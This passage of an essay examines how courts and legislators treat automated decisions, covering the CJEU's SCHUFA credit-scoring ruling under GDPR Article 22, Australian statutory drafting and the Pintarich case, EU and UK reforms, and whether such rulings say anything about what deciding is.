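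SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

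In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency such as SCHUFA makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but under its preamble a decision "may include a measure" affecting someone, and the automatic refusal of an online credit application is given as an example. The Court thought the concept was broad enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was clearly automated, and it affected people significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

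The Court also reasoned that if only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that Article 22 decisions require. The lender might have to give it to her, but generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay. If it is a decision at all, it is more like a jury's verdict than a judge's sentence, because it is a judgment about what is true, and the lender still has to decide what to do about it. But if lenders almost always refuse people with low scores, applicants have good reason to care most about how the score is produced, just as defendants would care most about how the jury reached its verdict if judges imposed the same sentence after almost every guilty verdict.

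The ruling makes it hard to tell whether a particular calculation is a decision. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone below a fixed number, while at the other a loan officer reads the whole application and often lends to people with low scores. Calculating the score would count as an automated decision in the first case and probably not in the second. The Court didn't specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for it to count, and SCHUFA might not know how each bank used its scores. Yet the credit agency, and not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

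The Court left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised credit scores under one of the exceptions, rather than banning them.

### The law in 2026

Australian legislators can avoid the problem in Pintarich's case by saying in a statute whose decision it is. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises departments on drafting, a computer system can make an administrative decision under legislation only if that legislation expressly authorises it to. The legislation must also nominate someone with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or senior official, and typically provides that this person "is taken to" have made the system's decision. The Office recommends that departments get legal advice before they automate decisions that call for judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person.

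Australia still lacks a general law on automated decisions by government. A royal commission called for one in 2023, after finding that Robodebt, an automated debt recovery scheme, was unlawful. In July 2026 the government made the Attorney-General responsible for developing a framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*). From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require privacy policies to include key details about automated decisions (HSF Kramer, *What is ADM?*, 2025).

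In the EU, Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, criticises the European Commission for wanting to move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text left this change out. The member states approved a text on 21 October 2026, but according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position. The existing article applies until they agree on a new one.

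The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which includes credit scoring. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks this wording largely repeats regulators' earlier guidance.

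The Act makes a bigger difference to what organisations may do. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift on 5 February 2026 from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations can now usually let a computer make a significant decision about someone, provided they inform that person, let her respond and contest the decision, and have a human intervene if she asks. Tighter restrictions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

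Suppose a bank employee spends 18 seconds approving each of a computer's loan refusals and has never overturned one. Her involvement is probably not meaningful, so the refusals would count as solely automated. The bank could test this by including some refusals with obvious mistakes and seeing whether she catches them.

The Act uses a different test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An intelligence officer who approved a computer's recommendations at the same speed would have had the opportunity to reject each one, so his decisions would not be entirely automated, however little attention he paid.

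A minister can also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. Parliament defined when a decision is solely automated and let ministers adjust that definition, but the new articles don't define "decision".

### Whether the rulings are about deciding

The Australian and European rulings are compatible. Pintarich's case was about whether an official had used a legal power, and OQ's was about whether she had certain rights against a company. Neither court held that a computer had decided anything in its own right, so neither had to consider whether a program can meet the philosophical conditions for deciding.

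The Court's ruling on SCHUFA's scores is mainly about who should have to justify and explain a score, so it is limited evidence about what deciding is. Suppose EU law had required lenders to get a full explanation of every score and pass it on to applicants. SCHUFA would have produced the same scores, and banks would have relied on them just as much. But the Court would have had less reason to call the scores decisions, because the gap in people's protection would have been smaller. Even the Court's argument from the wording of Article 22 is about how an act affects people, not how anyone settled on it.

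Pintarich's case is somewhat better evidence. If the law had required the tax office to honour any letter it sent, he would not have had to pay the interest, and the majority could still have held that nobody had decided to cancel it. The majority also accepted that finding no decision might seem unfair, so they probably didn't choose their account of deciding to get a fair result. Their view also matches ordinary speech quite well. If asked that Monday whether Celantano had decided to cancel the interest, colleagues who knew what he was thinking would have said no.

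But this evidence doesn't help us choose between the action view and the passive view. The majority would have been satisfied whether Celantano reached a conclusion by an act of deciding or his deliberation simply ended in one. Their phrase "reaching a conclusion" could also mean either deciding to cancel the interest or judging that it would be right to cancel it. Kerr disagreed with them partly about which sense of "decision" matters. A court order that the judge didn't intend is a decision in the sense of a result, but the majority also required the event of reaching a conclusion.

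The Australian drafting practice shows that legislators can make someone responsible without claiming that she decided anything. If a computer refuses a licence, a statute can treat the head of the department as having made the decision, even if she has never heard of the applicant.
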